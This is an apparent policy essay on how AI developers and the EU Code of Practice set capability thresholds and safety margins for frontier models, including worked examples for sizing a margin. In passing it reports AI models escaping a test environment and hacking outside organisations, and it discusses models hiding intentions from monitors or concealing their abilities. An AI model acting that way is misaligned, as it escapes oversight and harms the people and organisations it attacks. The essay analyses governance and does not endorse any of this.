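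The new wording may well describe the danger more accurately, but outsiders have good reason to be suspicious when a company rewrites a threshold that a model is approaching. The choice also had consequences, because the old policy's stronger safeguards were meant for roughly the kind of threat that Anthropic believes the model faces. Anthropic thinks a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the model.

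Google DeepMind's thresholds have become vaguer too. In 2024, its first critical level for AI research gave the example of a model that could triple the pace of algorithmic progress. In 2025 the example was a doubling of AI progress, and the 2026 version mentions only a substantial acceleration. One of the new tracked levels gives less advance warning than it appears to, because Google DeepMind used almost the same words to define a critical level in 2025. It covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that the company cannot rule out their seriously undermining human control. The 2025 framework called for automated monitoring of the model's reasoning in high-stakes uses. The company now assesses the risk periodically and adds such monitoring if it considers the risk unacceptable without it.

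Thresholds can still be ambiguous when they include numbers. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a doubling in the rate of progress that plausibly owes a lot to AI doing the research. On METR's measure, growth rose from about 3.3-fold to tenfold a year. That is close to a doubling in Anthropic's sense, because two years at the old rate would give about elevenfold growth. It does not mean that any model has crossed the threshold, since METR's tasks cover only part of what AI can do and Epoch AI connects the speed-up with reasoning models. In June, Anthropic used its own index of abilities and found no sustained doubling due to AI.

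Both companies have also made their promises more conditional. In 2025 Anthropic committed to restricting a model's release, and pausing training if necessary, when it lacked the required safeguards. Since February 2026 it has separated the steps it plans to take on its own from those it recommends to the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide steps alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It also says that some of the strongest safeguards may be impossible without help from governments. The argument about competition is serious, but a buffer only provides time to build safeguards, and it is of little use if nobody can build them in that time.

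The 2026 policy gives outsiders more to examine. Anthropic must explain in its Risk Reports why it considers its remaining risks justified, and it could still decide to pause. But external review is required only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. A trust that helps govern the company can request a review earlier. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether a model near the threshold has crossed it. According to the GovAI review, Google DeepMind's framework doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

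## The safety margin required by the EU Code of Practice

Anthropic and Google DeepMind chose their own buffers and later stopped giving numbers for them. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, now requires developers who sign its Safety and Security chapter to include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The Code lists the uncertainties that the margin must cover but does not specify its size.

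### A voluntary way to meet a legal duty

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers must assess and reduce the risks from these models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes one way to do so, and explains that companies that voluntarily sign it can show they comply with the Act by following it.

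Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, and xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Euronews reported that Meta refused on the grounds that the Code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). Companies that don't sign still have to meet the Act's requirements in another way, and the Code informs the Commission's assessment of these alternatives, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*.

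The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

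The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler, reports that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. In July, OpenAI models had escaped a restricted test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports on an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, and on doubts about whether the Act covers such escapes. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and that the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people.

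In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how they had changed their risk assessments. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter urging the EU to follow up with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. The only Commission steps reported so far were requests for information, so nobody yet knows what safety margin it would accept.

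### What Measure 4.1 requires

The full wording is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories first identify the systemic risks from their model, which always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. For each of these risks, Measure 4.1 requires "risk tiers", levels of ability much like the capability thresholds in company policies. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the level the model has reached.

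Signatories then explain how they use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. They must include a safety margin in that decision. Under Measure 4.2, they may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if they judge the risks acceptable. If they don't, or can foresee that they soon won't, they must act before continuing, such as by adding safeguards or restricting the release.

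The margin must take into account "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in three areas. The first is the sources of risk, for which the Code gives the example of "capability improvements after the time of assessment". Developers used to cover such improvements with buffers measured in effective compute.

The second area is the risk assessments themselves. The Code gives two examples, "under-elicitation of model evaluations" and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Historical accuracy is the more unusual example because it directs developers to their own record. A company whose earlier assessments were too optimistic has a reason to keep a larger margin next time.

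The third area is the effectiveness of safeguards, which may end up "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". A jailbreak circumvents a safeguard. A setting deactivated Anthropic's biology classifiers on its contractor platforms, and a model that learned to hide its intentions from a monitor would subvert that monitor.

These examples cover most of the gaps in the earlier cases, including adversarial ones. The main omission is the gap between what a model can do and the damage people might do with it. A tier describes the first as a proxy for the second, and the proxy may be wrong even if the tests are accurate. The word "limitations", applied to assessments, is broad enough to include this gap, but a developer could easily overlook it.

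### No number and no method

The only standard for the margin's size is that it must "be appropriate for the systemic risk". Measure 4.1 gives no percentage, confidence level or formula, and no method for combining the three kinds of uncertainty.

Suppose a developer accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a catastrophe. It believes that later improvements could triple the risk, that its tests may have understated the risk by a factor of 2, and that failing safeguards could multiply it by 5. If all three happen together, the risk is 30 times the estimate, so the developer needs an estimate below 1 in 30,000. If it allows only for the largest of the three, an estimate below 1 in 5,000 is enough, and it could still say that it had taken every uncertainty into account.

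Most developers don't have such numbers anyway. Measure 3.4 requires them to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but lets them use words such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of numbers. If L is a word, they can't calculate the L − d from the first section. The margin then becomes a rule for doubtful cases, such as treating a model as "critical" whenever the evidence doesn't clearly place it lower.

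Other parts of the Code would help a developer calculate a margin. Signatories normally have to update the risk reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one is about to replace it. A margin for later improvements should therefore cover about six months. At the latest pace reported by METR, the length of the tasks that models can do grows 3.2-fold in that time.

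The "historical accuracy" example also suggests a way to set the margin. Suppose a company compares ten past assessments with what users later got the same models to do, and finds that the worst assessment was too low by a factor of 1.6. If the next assessment is like the earlier ones, there is a 1 in 11 chance that its error will be the largest of the eleven, so a margin of 1.6 has about a 91 percent chance of being enough. This works only while the errors have the same causes, so it would fail if a new model began to hide its abilities.

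Measure 7.2 requires signatories to give the AI Office a report on each model that includes "details of the safety margins" and the foreseeable conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold. The Office receives the report unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise. At most a summary is published, so a company may have given the Office a number that outsiders can't see.

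### How the companies answer

OpenAI gives the most direct public answer in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is both the public summary of the framework required by the Code and OpenAI's framework under California law. When the company decides whether to accept the remaining risk, it reviews the tiers and will "incorporate appropriate safety margins". Its one example is that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out that a new threshold had been reached", even without direct evidence. It also treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may be able to do in real use.

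The example is a reasonable response to weak tests, and it resembles Anthropic's decision to introduce stronger safeguards in May 2025. But it covers only part of what Measure 4.1 requires. Once OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold, it still has to decide whether its safeguards are strong enough, and the example doesn't show how much room OpenAI leaves for them to fail. OpenAI also sets pass marks in advance for its automated tests, to indicate when a model may have reached a tier. The sections on acceptable risk, tiers and safeguards don't state how far below the tier these marks are.

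The framework describes no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Even if it does, manipulation is one of the four risks for which the Code requires measurable tiers, and a safety margin has to be measured from a limit. The unpublished version of the framework may contain more.

Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law "and other regulatory requirements", separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework's announcement describes tiers for evaluating models but doesn't mention a safety margin. The closest thing to one in Anthropic's voluntary policies was its earlier burden of proof. The closest thing in Google DeepMind's public framework is its alert thresholds, which also don't include a number.

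The template framework in METR (2025), which is based on the Code, doesn't specify the size of the margin either. It repeats the Code's adjective in the phrase "appropriate safety margins", so a company could copy this line without deciding how large its margin should be.

### Whether the Code should fix a size

There are good reasons not to put a single number in the Code. The four risks have no common unit. A developer can measure how long a cyberattack takes a model, but a factor of 3 in hours has no clear meaning for political manipulation. The measurements are also immature, as Anthropic said when it dropped its sixfold buffer. The Code describes finding the best safety methods as "an evolving challenge", and Anthropic stressed flexibility when it announced it would sign the Code.

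A fixed numerical margin based on the tests of 2025 could also have become obsolete quickly. The experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter pointed to this problem with the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, which covered only a handful of models when the Act passed. They cited estimates that it would cover hundreds within a few years, though they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies.

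The argument against leaving the size of the margin open is that outsiders can't check it. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office has to enforce rules whose key terms the companies partly define themselves. Companies' choices about what counts as a conclusive test, or when to stop testing, affect how safe a model is, but companies don't have to disclose them as choices. She proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating them.

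GovAI finds the same problem in biology. Companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so their risk evaluations are hard to compare. The evaluations also focus on public releases and pay less attention to access programmes for selected users. A margin that is large enough for a public model with strict classifiers may be too small for a version with fewer safeguards.

An open standard can still rule out the worst cases. In the earlier example, a developer considers a model dangerous once it can do 40-hour tasks. If the developer sets its alert threshold at 36 hours and abilities double every 3.6 months, the margin lasts little more than two weeks. The AI Office could reasonably object that this ignores improvements after the assessment. It would find it harder to object to a threshold of 12 hours, which covers six months of progress but leaves almost nothing for weak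 tests or the time needed to build safeguards. The developer could call 12 hours appropriate, and to prove otherwise the Office would need its own evidence about the tests, which a unit of about 40 people may not have time to collect.

The AI Office could make the duty easier to audit without changing the Code. US reactor regulation likewise requires only "a high level of probability", and the NRC's staff chose the figure of 95 percent. The Code is meant to be read together with any guidance from the AI Office, so the Office could explain what it expects. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) already interprets the Code's rules on who inside a company is responsible for risk, and includes a detailed checklist. Similar guidance on Measure 4.1 could require each company to state its margin for each of the three uncertainties, the evidence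 behind it and whether earlier margins were large enough. Companies could still choose margins of different sizes, but the Office could compare them.

### Limits on the risk itself

A more ambitious proposal is to set the limit in terms of harm instead of ability. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls this a risk threshold. One of its examples is a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Such a limit has a unit and applies directly to the harm people care about. A capability threshold only implies an acceptable level of harm, which the company may never have worked out.

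They admit that risk thresholds are harder to evaluate reliably than capability thresholds. For now, they recommend that companies define a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on those.

An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a regulator accepts at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a model enables a mass poisoning. Analysts expect 50 people a year to make a serious attempt, each with a 1 in 100 chance of getting past the safeguards. If someone who gets past them succeeds with probability p, the yearly risk is about

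50 × 0.01 × p = 0.5p,

so p has to stay below 0.002. That is now a threshold for the model's ability to help a novice. If the number of attempts and the chance of getting past the safeguards could each be three times higher than estimated, the risk is up to nine times higher, and the tightened threshold is about 0.00022.

Testing either value would be very difficult. By the sample-size formula for reactors, showing with 95 percent confidence that p is below 0.002 would require about 1,500 novices to try with the model's help and all fail. The tightened threshold would require about 13,500. The 50 attempts and the 1 in 100 chance are also guesses about people who try to stay hidden. The calculation therefore can't establish that the model is safe, but it does show which guesses matter most, and a critic who expects 500 attempts can recalculate the threshold.

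The Code already allows a numerical limit. Tiers may include risk estimates, and one of the Code's sample formats for these estimates combines a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, but OpenAI gives no probability at which that risk becomes unacceptable.

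Companies have a reason not to publish the other half, because they would have to state how large a chance of mass death they consider acceptable. Koessler and colleagues think that regulators should ultimately set risk thresholds, because the public bears much of the risk. The Code currently leaves that choice to the companies. The chairs of the drafting group recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years, which would make 2027 the first opportunity to change this.
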